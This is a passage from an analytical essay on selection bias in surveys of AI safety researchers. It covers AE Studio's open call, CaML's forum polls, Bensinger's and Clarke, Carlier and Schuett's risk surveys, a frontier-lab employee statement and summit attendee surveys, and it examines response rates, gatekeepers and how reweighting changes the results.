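Such a list can show that at least one person at a leading company answered. It also shows that the survey link reached a good part of the field that had grown up around the forums. But one respondent is enough to put an employer on the list, so it could have come from as few as 24 people, with the other hundred working alone or in training. An entry for OpenAI might represent one junior engineer or ten senior researchers. Since disclosure was optional, an employer's absence is only weak evidence that nobody there answered.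 Google DeepMind, which had one of the largest safety teams, is not on the list, but people there may have answered without saying where they worked.

Several entries on the list are training programs or small independent projects. Carnegie Mellon and Dalhousie are the only universities listed by name, although the Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford. The list would probably include more universities if many academics who work on robustness or reliability had answered.

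To support a claim about representativeness, AE Studio would have needed the number of respondents and the total number of safety researchers at each employer. If ten people from a team of forty had responded, for example, a reader could at least say that the survey had reached a quarter of the team. A survey that invites named people has a known denominator from the start.

#### The $40 donation

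A payment for taking part raises the number of responses and can also change who responds. One respondent wrote in the comments that he had filled in the survey because someone had promoted it in AI Safety Camp's internal Slack. The camp's funding was in doubt at the time, and he wanted it to get the $40. He was not sure he had done enough alignment work to count as a researcher.

The record of donations fits his account. Of the 93 donations from the alignment survey, 37 went to AI Safety Camp and 26 to MATS, so two training programs received about two-thirds of the money. FAR AI came third with 11. AE Studio pointed out that AI Safety Camp had publicly said it needed funds, which could have prompted people with no connection to the camp to choose it, and that only 7 of 124 participants had said they were involved with it. Both points are fair, but someone who had attended the camp a year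 earlier might still read its Slack without listing it as a current affiliation, so 7 is better treated as a minimum. Nobody asked respondents how they had found the link, so the number who took the survey because of the donation is known only to be between a handful and 37.

AE Studio's calculation of $160 an hour does not remove this problem, because the money went to an organization on the menu rather than to the respondent. It was worth most to people who cared about one of those organizations and thought $40 would make a difference to it. Such people are more common around a small program short of funds than in a company's safety team.

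The mix of newer and more established respondents affects the results, because the two groups answered differently. The same commenter used AE Studio's public data tool to split the sample and found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown, against about 75% of those who had not. He asked which group the analysis should rely on. AE Studio said that both figures were interesting, that it preferred to leave the data unfiltered and let readers filter it themselves, and that its main findings still held after such filtering.

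Majorities of both published and unpublished respondents want a pause, so no mixture of the two groups would reverse the result. The size of the overall majority could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, however, so a claim such as "two-thirds of alignment researchers want a pause" depends on how many unpublished people happened to see the link. Filtering for published respondents does not remove all of the selection bias, because those who remain still read a forum or knew someone who did. Their answers may be a poor guide to the views of published researchers who never saw the call.

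### A comparison with the EA Survey

AE Studio's parallel survey allows a partial test of open calls, because its results can be compared with those of a much larger survey of the same movement. About 250 effective altruists answered AE Studio's call, and on average they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, used about 3,000 answers collected in 2022 and found global poverty and AI risk level at the top, with AI risk first among highly engaged respondents. AE Studio suggested that its own sample was narrower and more actively involved. A member of the EA Survey team replied that such a sample should have favoured AI risk more, since more than 500 employees of EA organizations in the larger survey had also put AI risk and biosecurity ahead. AE Studio's respondents had predicted that effective altruists would favour AI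 risk, so their predictions matched the larger survey better than their own opinions did.

The difference in results cannot be attributed entirely to the recruitment channel, because the questions also differed. AE Studio asked how "promising" each cause was, while the EA Survey asked how much priority it should have. When a supplementary EA survey asked people to divide up resources, global health received 29.7% and AI risk 23.2%, and global health also came first among the highly engaged. The EA Survey is not a random sample either. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone engaged with the movement, "however loosely", and in one earlier wave 29% of respondents arrived through the EA Forum, the largest single source. The comparison is therefore between a small self-selected sample and a large one recruited through more channels. It gives good reason to distrust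 the ranking from AE Studio's 250 people, but it does not show how much of the difference came from who answered.

### The CaML polls of 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In 2026 it polled EA Forum readers on 15 statements about alignment, and they could rate their agreement from −5 to +5. CaML advertised the polls on LessWrong and in an open thread on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large rationalist readership, but people could vote only on the EA Forum. It had already put 14 of the statements to 14 researchers it had chosen, who answered in private.

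The 15 forum polls received 1,444 votes in total, an average of 96 per poll, and one poll received 73. The same person could vote in all 15, so the total counts votes rather than people. Voters did not have to be researchers. The results are best read as the opinions of about a hundred interested readers, an unknown share of whom work on AI safety.

The panel and forum voters differed most on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risk. Forum voters leaned against the statement, averaging −1.2, and the panel leaned in favour, averaging +1.2. They also differed on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. 84% of forum voters agreed, while the panel was close to evenly split, averaging +0.4. Some panel members said it would depend on details such as how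 strongly developers trained against the tools.

Howie Lempel, a reader, objected to the panel's make-up. By his count, about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering (s-risks), and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers worked on such subjects, and thought the warning about this should have come before the end of the report. CaML agreed that the panel leaned towards s-risks, said it had wanted people who had thought deeply about the subject, and offered to make this clear at the top.

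The choice of panel members could account for the entire gap between the panel and the forum on s-risks. Suppose the seven panel members outside Lempel's count had averaged −1.2 on this question, as the forum did. The other seven would then need an average of +3.6 to bring the whole panel to +1.2. That is a strong opinion, but it is believable for people who have made suffering their life's work, and it is consistent with the wide spread of the panel's answers. The choice of members is a less obvious explanation for the gap on interpretability, because a concern for animals gives no clear reason to expect either answer. With only 14 people on the panel, though, two of them moving by five points each in the same direction would shift the average by 0.7.

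The forum sample is also skewed. The highest agreement in the exercise, 89%, was for including compassion among the characteristics that alignment promotes, which is CaML's mission. People who like a group's aims are more likely to notice its posts and answer its polls. The EA Forum also has many readers who care about animals, and CaML acknowledged that this might create a selection effect like the panel's. For future surveys, it suggested a separate form so that readers of LessWrong and other sites could answer on equal terms.

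The panel and the forum were not fully independent either. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, sat on the panel and also shared the polls with his readers. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward had posted CaML's first round of polls on the same forum in June (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026), and four other panel members had commented on it. Where the panel and forum agree, as they did that s-risk research is not on track, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two unconnected groups.

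Forum polls also let people read others' arguments before they vote. One participant in the second round changed an answer considerably after a comment from the organizers showed that he had misunderstood the question. That probably made the answer more accurate, but comments can also pull voters towards the prevailing opinion. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, a write-up of an earlier survey that went out by invitation, raises the same worry about respondents who had been following the discussion on the forum.

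Vague wording also affects who responds. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, said he would have liked to take part but could not answer, because terms such as "post-AGI" and "animal suffering" were so vague that his answer could have been anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If readers who want precise definitions don't vote, the remaining voters will be those more comfortable giving a quick impression.

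### Are online rationalists overrepresented?

A common complaint about surveys like these is that they present the opinions of online rationalists and effective altruists as those of AI safety researchers. An open call on LessWrong and the EA Forum certainly overrepresents readers of those sites, because nearly everyone in the sample reads at least one of them and not everyone in the field does. The size of the problem depends on what share of the field reads them, which nobody appears to have measured.

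Rethink Priorities estimated that 40% of EA Forum members answered the EA Survey. If the same share of alignment researchers who read the forums had answered AE Studio's call, its 125 answers would imply about 310 such readers. That is half of the 604 full-time equivalents in McAleese's technical count, so forum readers would be about twice as common in the sample as in the field. AE Studio was less well known than the EA Survey, so its response rate was probably lower and the number of readers higher. A 20% rate would imply 625 readers, more than McAleese's entire count. Under the narrow definition of the field, forum readers may therefore have been only mildly overrepresented in 2024.

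Under a wide definition of the field, the bias is severe. The same 310 readers would be only about 3% of the 9,634 authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as pure safety authors, so forum readers would be about thirty times as common in the sample as in the field. The 3% is likely too low, since some of those authors must read LessWrong without thinking of themselves as alignment researchers. Even if the real share were five times as high, the sample would still represent only a small part of the literature.

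Forum readers are not all rationalists, though critics often assume they are. According to AE Studio's summary of the written answers, which it produced with a language model, respondents thought the typical alignment researcher had more technical training and did more practical work on AI systems than the typical effective altruist or rationalist. They also described the community as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few leading thinkers. If they were right about the influence, a hundred answers from this community contain fewer independent judgments than a hundred from researchers who had never read one another's work.

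The direction in which opinions are skewed is less clear. Effective altruists with stronger ties to the movement tend to be more concerned about AI. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to causes focused on the long-term future and global catastrophes, compared with 29.7% for less engaged respondents. Safety researchers recruited through forums may likewise be more concerned about AI than colleagues who came to the subject through computer science. But this is an inference from a different population, and no open call has included enough of those colleagues to test it.

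Defenders of the forum surveys reply that much of the field gathered on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so posting a link there was the closest thing to notifying the whole field. This argument is a good one for the field's early years, and McAleese himself relied on a forum to find independent researchers for his 2022 count. AE Studio's list of employers shows that a forum post could still recruit respondents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research in 2024.

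The argument for open calls on forums gets weaker as the field grows, because newcomers have other ways in. Most safety papers at the leading conferences already come from outside the network that grew up around the forums, and someone on a training fellowship can now learn the subject from a course and a supervisor without reading LessWrong. Similarly, the share of EA Survey respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to single digits by 2024. The survey covers a different and larger group, so it does not show that safety researchers have stopped reading the site, but it does suggest that an open call in 2026 would miss a larger part of the field than AE Studio's did, even if it drew more responses.

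## Invitations through research organizations

Surveyors can invite researchers through their employers, so that the sample doesn't depend on who happens to read a forum that week. They choose the organizations, estimate how many people at each one do the relevant work, and can then calculate a response rate. Two teams that published surveys in 2021 used this method. They asked overlapping groups of people a similar question about existential risk from AI. The mean answer was about 0.40 in one survey and 0.23 in the other. These answers predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to what researchers think today, but the teams released enough detail to work out how much of the gap came from differences in who answered.

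### Two surveys of overlapping groups

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a reputation for pessimism about AI, ran one of these surveys in May 2021. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports the answers to two questions. In the first, respondents estimated the probability that the future's value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. In the second, they estimated the probability of the same outcome because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

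Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) used answers from August 2020 in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, and described five, including a takeover by a single hostile AI system and a war that AI makes worse. They also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI and released that result separately. This overall question is the closest match to Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the source of his figures in this table.

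| | Bensinger | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | May 2021 | August 2020 |
| People invited | about 117 | 135 |
| People who responded | 44 (38%) | 75 (56%) |
| Answer format | any probability | a choice of 33 values |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Respondents who named an employer | 27 | 43 |
| MIRI staff among them | 5 | 1 |

Four organizations were on both lists: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Bensinger added OpenAI, DeepMind and people who had recently left OpenAI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett listed no AI companies but added eight other groups, including the policy institute CSET, the Future of Life Institute and the academic AI institute Mila, along with some independent researchers. Their sample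 therefore drew on more small organizations and more people whose main subject was not advanced AI.

Bensinger planned to survey only technical safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, until a colleague who had seen his draft suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting. Nineteen technical or strategy researchers named one of the five original organizations as their employer, and 11 of them (58%) put the risk from too little safety research above 10%. This included 10 of the 15 who did technical work (67%) and one of the other four. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at these five organizations would put the risk that high. He thought the field had probably shifted since then, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. With only 15 technical researchers, one changed answer moves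 the percentage by almost 7 points.

Researchers in the other survey also disagreed sharply. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked them to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among the five scenarios and a catch-all. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Such wide disagreement makes a survey sensitive to selection, because the error in Meng's formula grows in proportion to the spread of opinion.

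### Gatekeepers

Bensinger sent his survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had suggested most of these former employees. At each of the other five organizations, he asked a representative to forward the survey to every colleague who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past.

A person who passes a survey invitation on to colleagues is a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers can reach people whose names the surveyor does not know, and a request from a colleague may get more answers than one from a stranger. But they also decide who fits the description, and the surveyor has to trust both their judgement and their headcount.

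The representatives applied Bensinger's instruction in different ways. The CHAI representative estimated the number of recipients from memory and thought the figure might be off by one or two. The FHI representative shared the survey widely and guessed that five to eight of the recipients might not really belong. At OpenAI, Barnes posted the survey in a Slack channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they met the description. Bensinger then used her guess at how many did.

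His total of 117 is therefore, as he writes, quite approximate. FHI's doubtful cases hardly matter, since removing them would raise the response rate only from 38% to 39% or 40%. The OpenAI Slack channel, where the survey worked much like an open call on a forum, could matter far more. Bensinger does not give Barnes's guess of how many channel members qualified. If, for illustration, she guessed 20 but all 85 in fact qualified, he would have invited 182 people and the response rate would be 24%.

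Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had a higher response rate than Bensinger. By the formula given earlier, their nonresponse bias would be about 70% of Bensinger's if respondents and nonrespondents differed by the same amount in both surveys. The higher rate doesn't improve coverage, though. They targeted researchers who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, and these researchers may well differ from colleagues who work on alignment every day but have never put a number on the risk.

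Forwarding also takes time. Some people received Bensinger's survey on 3 May and others not until 17 May, nine days before it closed. He checked whether late recipients answered less often, counting only respondents who had named an employer, and found almost no difference, with rates of about 30% for the earliest group, 29% for the middle one and 28% for the last. These rates are oddly high, since the 27 people who named an employer are only 23% of the 117 invited. The calculation must have left out about 24 of the people invited, perhaps because it omitted an organization that no respondent had named.

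*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. It recruited 272 experts through several channels but could track invitations in only two, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts (40% of the total) came through channels where the number of people invited is unknown. The study screened everyone at the start, requiring at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Such screening removes ineligible people from a sample but doesn't show how many eligible people never received an invitation.

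### The missing DeepMind respondents

None of the 44 respondents to Bensinger's survey gave DeepMind as their affiliation, but the affiliation field was optional and 17 left it empty. Anywhere from none to all of those 17 could have worked there, so the responses don't show whether DeepMind's researchers ignored the survey.

Respondents would have had a reason to leave their affiliation blank. Bensinger published the individual answers in a spreadsheet, without names but with affiliations. In a small team, colleagues may be able to guess who gave an unusual probability if the employer's name is next to it.

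It is also unclear how many people at DeepMind saw the invitation, because Bensinger describes what his contacts did at OpenAI, FHI and CHAI but not what happened at DeepMind. A lack of replies would be striking if the invitation reached thirty researchers there, but would mean very little if it reached two. A separate survey link for each organization would have resolved this, because the link records where a respondent came from. Separate links somewhat reduce anonymity, however, and people who notice that their link is unique to their employer may answer more cautiously or not at all.

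Respondents who left the employer field empty also answered differently, with a mean of 0.446, compared with 0.278 for those who named an employer other than MIRI. They were not a random subset of the sample, and any analysis by employer has to leave them out or guess where they worked.

### Reweighting by employer

Bensinger wondered whether his colleagues at MIRI had been more willing to respond than other invitees. MIRI staff made up 17 of the 117 people he invited (about 15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (about 19%). On these figures, MIRI was only slightly overrepresented. In the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, however, 1 of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI.

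The difference matters because MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic than anyone else. The five from MIRI gave a mean of 0.80, and the other 22 gave a mean of 0.278. Weighting can show how much this affected the comparison. The calculation that follows is the author's own, from figures that the two teams released. If w is MIRI's share of the sample, then

mean = w × 0.80 + (1 − w) × 0.278

With 5 MIRI respondents out of 27, w is 0.185 and the mean is about 0.375. At the other survey's share, 1 in 43, w falls to 0.023 and the mean to about 0.29. Each MIRI answer then counts as about an eighth of a response, and each other answer as 1.2 responses. With the same answers, the gap to 0.23 shrinks from 0.145 to 0.06, so the number of respondents from one organization accounts for 58% of the original gap.

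Using 0.29 makes the two surveys more comparable, but it is not a better estimate of what the field believed. That would require setting w to MIRI's true share of the field, and 1 in 43 is only its share in the other survey. Setting w to MIRI's share of Bensinger's invitations would give a mean of 0.354. Dropping MIRI from both surveys avoids having to choose a share. Bensinger's mean is then 0.278. If the 43 people who named an employer in the other survey had the same mean as all 75 respondents, that survey's mean without MIRI would be between 0.21 and 0.24, whatever its one MIRI respondent answered. The remaining gap is again roughly 0.06.

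MIRI's influence could be larger if some of the 17 respondents who did not state an employer worked there. Suppose the MIRI staff among the 17 had the same mean as the MIRI staff who named their employer, and the rest had the same mean as the other respondents who named one. Five or six of the 17 would then have to be from MIRI to produce their overall mean of 0.446. In that case, MIRI staff would make up about a quarter of all 44 respondents, their response rate would be about 62%, compared with 34% for everyone else, and Bensinger's check would have missed most of that difference. Reducing MIRI's share to 1 in 43 would then remove about two-thirds of the gap between 0.40 and 0.23. But the 17 may instead have included worried people from elsewhere, such as people who had just left OpenAI.

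Reweighting explains much less of the difference between the medians. The median was 0.30 for Bensinger's whole sample and 0.26 for the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI, which is still more than twice the 0.10 in the other survey. MIRI's staff therefore explain a good part of the difference in means but rather little of the difference in medians, because a few very high answers can raise a mean while barely moving a median.

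### Other explanations for the gap

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including those caused by deliberate misuse. Bensinger asked only about losses from AI systems not doing what their users intended. The broader question produced lower probabilities, although taken literally it should have produced higher ones.

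If wording explains the gap, it must be because the phrases bring different outcomes to mind. "Drastically less than it could have been" may suggest a good future that falls short of a better one, while "existential catastrophe" may suggest extinction, even when it is defined more broadly. Comments from Bensinger's respondents support the point about the first phrase. One wrote that it could mean either a great future that might have been better still or the destruction of the world, and that their answer was a compromise between the two. Another answered 0.5 but thought the answer would be closer to 0.15 on the most plausible narrow reading.

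The other definition also caused confusion. A reader pointed out that, strictly, it covered a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented if someone had built it in time. The surveyors replied that they had intended to include such cases and should have made that clear. A respondent remembered not knowing whether to count them. Counting them would raise the estimates, so this confusion does not help explain why the estimates were low.

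The answer formats also differed. Bensinger let people write any probability. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of values from 0.0001% to 100%, of which 14 were below 10% and only two above 90%. The middle value was 20%. Bensinger argued that having many fine distinctions at the low end made low answers look more normal. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in medians, since it would affect typical respondents and not only the extremes. Confirming it would have required giving each format to a random half of the same sample.

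Chance cannot easily explain the whole gap, but it could explain the part that remains after reweighting. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.25 in both surveys and the respondents were random draws, which they were not, the standard error of the difference between samples of 44 and 75 would be about 0.05. The gap of 0.17 is more than three times that. With only Bensinger's 22 respondents from named employers other than MIRI, the standard error rises to about 0.06, the same size as the remaining gap, so there is little reason to look for a deeper explanation.

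Bensinger acknowledged that respondents knew he put a high probability on AI risk, and that some had probably followed the forum argument that led him to run the survey. This could have raised people's answers or made those who agreed with him more likely to respond. It is also hard to tell how much his working at MIRI affected the number of respondents from there, since they got the survey from a colleague.

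OpenAI was the largest addition to Bensinger's list of organizations, and its respondents lowered his result by giving a mean of about 0.21. That addition therefore doesn't support the suspicion that he had surveyed more alarmed organizations. Bensinger also noticed that people with high estimates left more comments on the substance of the questions, so readers who know the survey mainly from its quoted comments will think its respondents were more pessimistic than they were.

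### Staff of the frontier companies

The leading AI companies now employ many of the field's researchers, and outsiders have no list of them. A surveyor needs somebody inside to forward the invitation, and that person's employer may care how the results look. The companies can survey their own staff directly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic used a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether its model Opus 4.6 could do the work of entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well the model worked on its own had become too easy to be informative, so its conclusion about the risk rested mainly on those 16 answers. METR could review the conclusion but could not draw its own sample of Anthropic's researchers.

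The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is trying to survey AI company employees from outside. Its anonymous questionnaire is open to anyone working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and covers what stops people from raising concerns. AIWI has no staff list, so it checks that respondents are who they claim to be by recruiting through "verified entry points", asking for trivial details that only insiders should know, and looking for contradictory answers.

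AIWI does not require respondents to name their employer, which makes sense for people who fear retaliation. But as a result, AIWI may not know how many answers came from each company, let alone what share of the staff they represent. AIWI promises on its survey page that it collects no metadata, but further down the page it explains that it monitors metadata on how people complete the form. Nervous employees might well stop when they read this, while employees with a grievance have more reason than their colleagues to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

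Far more employees have signed a public statement. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It soon had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. With the publicity, the count rose to 1,324 within the week, according to the blogger Simon Willison, and Fortune (2026) still put it at more than 1,300 in September.

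The statement is good evidence that over a thousand people at these companies were willing to support that request. It cannot be used to estimate what share of their colleagues agree, because there was nowhere to record a "no" or a "don't know". Someone who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, disliked open letters, or worried about what a manager would think. The organizers did let people sign anonymously. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on the first day, 267 of 1,134 signatures, almost a quarter, had no name.

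Andrew Trask estimated the share of staff who signed at each company by dividing the number of signatures by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Trask's estimates as 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. These figures are a rough minimum for support at each company, so the true level at Anthropic could be anything from about 10% upwards.

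The denominator for Google DeepMind, 10,219, also appears to be DeepMind's workforce, while the signatures come from all of Google and include at least one from its cloud business. The headcounts for all three companies include everyone from researchers to sales staff, and the signatories include a recruiter and an account executive as well as heads of alignment teams. The list is therefore not a sample of AI safety researchers. A reader who wanted their views would have to pick them out by job title, which many signatories did not give.

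Anthropic's part here resembles MIRI's in Bensinger's survey. Anthropic's employees made up about 21% of Trask's count but half of the signatories. Treating the signatories as representative of frontier company staff therefore gives Anthropic's employees more than twice their proper weight. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, which may have made signing feel safe for some employees and unnecessary for others.

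The signatories also agree on less than a reader might assume from the headline number. Mowshowitz points out that the drafters asked only for the means to slow down later. They avoided the word "pause" and any explicit account of the worst dangers, he says, so that people could sign without accepting either. One OpenAI signatory wrote that the companies must coordinate to slow down to survive, while another wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and saw a thousand beautiful futures ahead. These two people might have given opposite answers to AE Studio's question, which asked whether respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

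To find out how many employees agree with the statement's request, a company could draw 300 names at random from its staff directory and ask those people in a confidential questionnaire whether they agree, disagree or are unsure. An outside body could collect the answers so that managers never see who gave them. If 270 people replied, their answers would estimate opinion in that company far better than another thousand signatures would.

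## Surveys of summit and conference attendees

Event organizers have a list of everyone who registered, so they can calculate an exact response rate for a survey of attendees. But the list covers only the people at that event, and at some events the organizers chose every attendee.

### Four filters

A researcher's answer appears in the published results of an event survey only if the organizers invite or admit her and she attends, fills in the questionnaire, and agrees to publication. Each of these conditions can shift the average answer, and not always in the same direction.

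The Centre for Effective Altruism's Summit on Existential Security is invitation-only. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023), published before that year's event, describes how the organizers drew up a guest list of about 160. A committee of eight advisers picked some people for their work and for how helpful they might be to other guests. The organizers also asked about 25 people to recommend less well-known people in their networks. A researcher whom none of these 33 or so people knew still had little chance of an invitation.

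Public events are also subject to selection bias, because the title and speaker influence who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a public lecture at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the lecture, 93% of the 89 people in the main analysis agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Opinion may have shifted in two years, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but the lecture's title very likely attracted people who were already worried.

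Some people decline an invitation because of teaching or childcare, which has little to do with their opinions about AI. Others decline because they think the event is a waste of time, and their absence is more likely to bias the results.

Conference attendees who don't answer a survey may differ in their views from those who do. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll that asked four groups when machines would match humans at most professions. Two of the groups were conference audiences. Of the 88 people polled from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 43 (49%) responded, as did 72 of the 111 (65%) from a pair of conferences on AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference and a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased and any talk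 of imminent superintelligence misguided.

Müller and Bostrom had sent each person in these groups a unique link, so they knew who had not responded. They picked 28 nonrespondents at random from the philosophy conference and a list of highly cited AI researchers, and pressed them by email to respond. Three did, and their predicted dates were on average earlier than the means for their groups. These answers did not support the worry that sceptics had stayed away, but the 25 who still had not answered may have included the people most like Dreyfus.

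Consent to publication is a less common source of selection bias. The February 2026 summit survey covers only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly, and the organizers acknowledge that this adds to the bias from attendance. They did not publish how many people attended or how many answered but withheld consent. Attendees might withhold consent because their employer is sensitive about the subject, or because their estimate is unusual enough for colleagues to recognize.

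Organizers can measure the effect of this filter because they have the withheld answers. Suppose they had withheld answers from another 21 people, whose mean risk estimate was 20%. The mean for all 80 would be 30%, compared with 34% for the 59. If the 21 had allowed the organizers to include their answers in totals, the organizers could have published the 30% mean without identifying anybody.

If the 2026 summit was as large as the one planned for 2023, the 59 respondents were 37% of the attendees. The mean for all 160 attendees could then be between 13% and 76%, depending on the views of the other 101. The median could be almost anything, because more than half of the answers would be missing. The true figures are unlikely to be near these extremes, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who did not respond.

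### What the 59 attendees answered

Estimates of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, but they varied widely. Half were between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. Some of the spread comes from different readings of "disempowerment", which could lead two people who expect the same future to give quite different numbers. One respondent put the risk of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count futures in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence.

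The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. About 22% of respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% thought so for 2035. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said that counting manual work had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years.

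The organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Support was strongest for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize lasting power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more of this work, and the average score was +0.78. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, long the field's central concern, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less. Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

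The organizers' write-up also lists points of broad consensus, for instance that a shortage of talent limits the field more than a shortage of money. Because these points come from memos that attendees wrote for the event, and the write-up does not report how many attendees agreed with each one, they should not be quoted as survey results.

### Whose views the summit gathered

A commenter named Jan objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a single cluster of views, which Jan labelled "EA/Constellation/Trajan House". Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford are workplaces shared by many people in effective altruism and AI safety. Jan guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and said that the survey mostly amplified already prominent voices. One organizer accepted that the description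 was fair for an event about existential risk.

Another critic thought this reply missed Jan's point, because several groups outside the cluster also care about existential risk. The critic named five: the people around MIRI, the Pause AI movement, academic machine learning researchers, researchers who study sociopolitical or multi-agent safety, and the people around Anthropic. The critic considered this last group more favourable to racing ahead. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented.

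Nobody can check the 30% figure because Jan did not say whether it was a share of people, publications or ideas. Its importance also depends on how much other researchers disagree with the cluster. If all 59 respondents belonged to the cluster, the cluster made up 30% of the field, and 40% of the other researchers wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, support across the whole field would be 50%, compared with 73% in the survey. If 70% of the others wanted more, support would be 71%.

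Including the missing groups would move the risk estimate in different directions. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% in Bensinger's 2021 survey, and supporters of a pause are probably also more worried than average. Academic machine learning researchers are probably less worried. Adding five people who answered 80% would raise the summit's mean from 34% to 38%, and also adding ten who answered 10% would bring it back to 34%. The critics gave good reasons to think the summit left out parts of the field, but those reasons do not show whether 34% is too high or too low.

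The second critic also questioned the write-up's description of the attendees as leaders and key thinkers. The critic would apply those words to only a few people in each group, and thought that averaging across a gathering of this size combines people at very different levels. The plans for the 2023 summit support this objection. Labenz and Thomson wrote that they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work, and expected the event to be especially useful to those with fewer connections. If the 2026 organizers chose guests in a similar way, "summit attendees" is the safer description.

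The critic suggested that a better measure of diversity would be whether the organizers had invited the biggest critics of the consensus from each group, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky from MIRI, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. This is a sensible test for a discussion, where one good critic can change the argument, but it works less well for a survey, because a handful of critics among 59 respondents would barely change the median.

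### What a reading list could change

Jan also complained that the organizers had promoted a conclusion and then found it in their survey. Several widely read memos by prominent people argued for giving AI-enabled human takeover a higher priority, and Jan said the organizers had featured them in the reading list. The organizer agreed that some people had answered after reading the memos and the agenda and thought many had probably answered earlier, but admitted not having the full data. The organizer also said that the team soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did well, while some that the team had initially featured did less well.

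The votes do not show whether a memo persuaded the attendees who voted for it or whether they already agreed with it.

Kestin and Soares asked the same questions before and after the Harvard lecture, which gives better evidence of how much an event can change its audience's views. Of the 15 people who had previously heard or read a little about existential risk from AI, 60% raised their estimate of it. Of the 32 who had heard or read a great deal, 22% raised their estimate and 3% lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. With only ten experts, a result of zero is compatible with a true share of up to about a quarter raising their estimate.

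Soares gave the lecture and Kestin moderated the discussion, so people may have felt some pressure to report more worry afterwards. That would exaggerate any increase in worry, which strengthens the finding that well-informed people's views shifted little.

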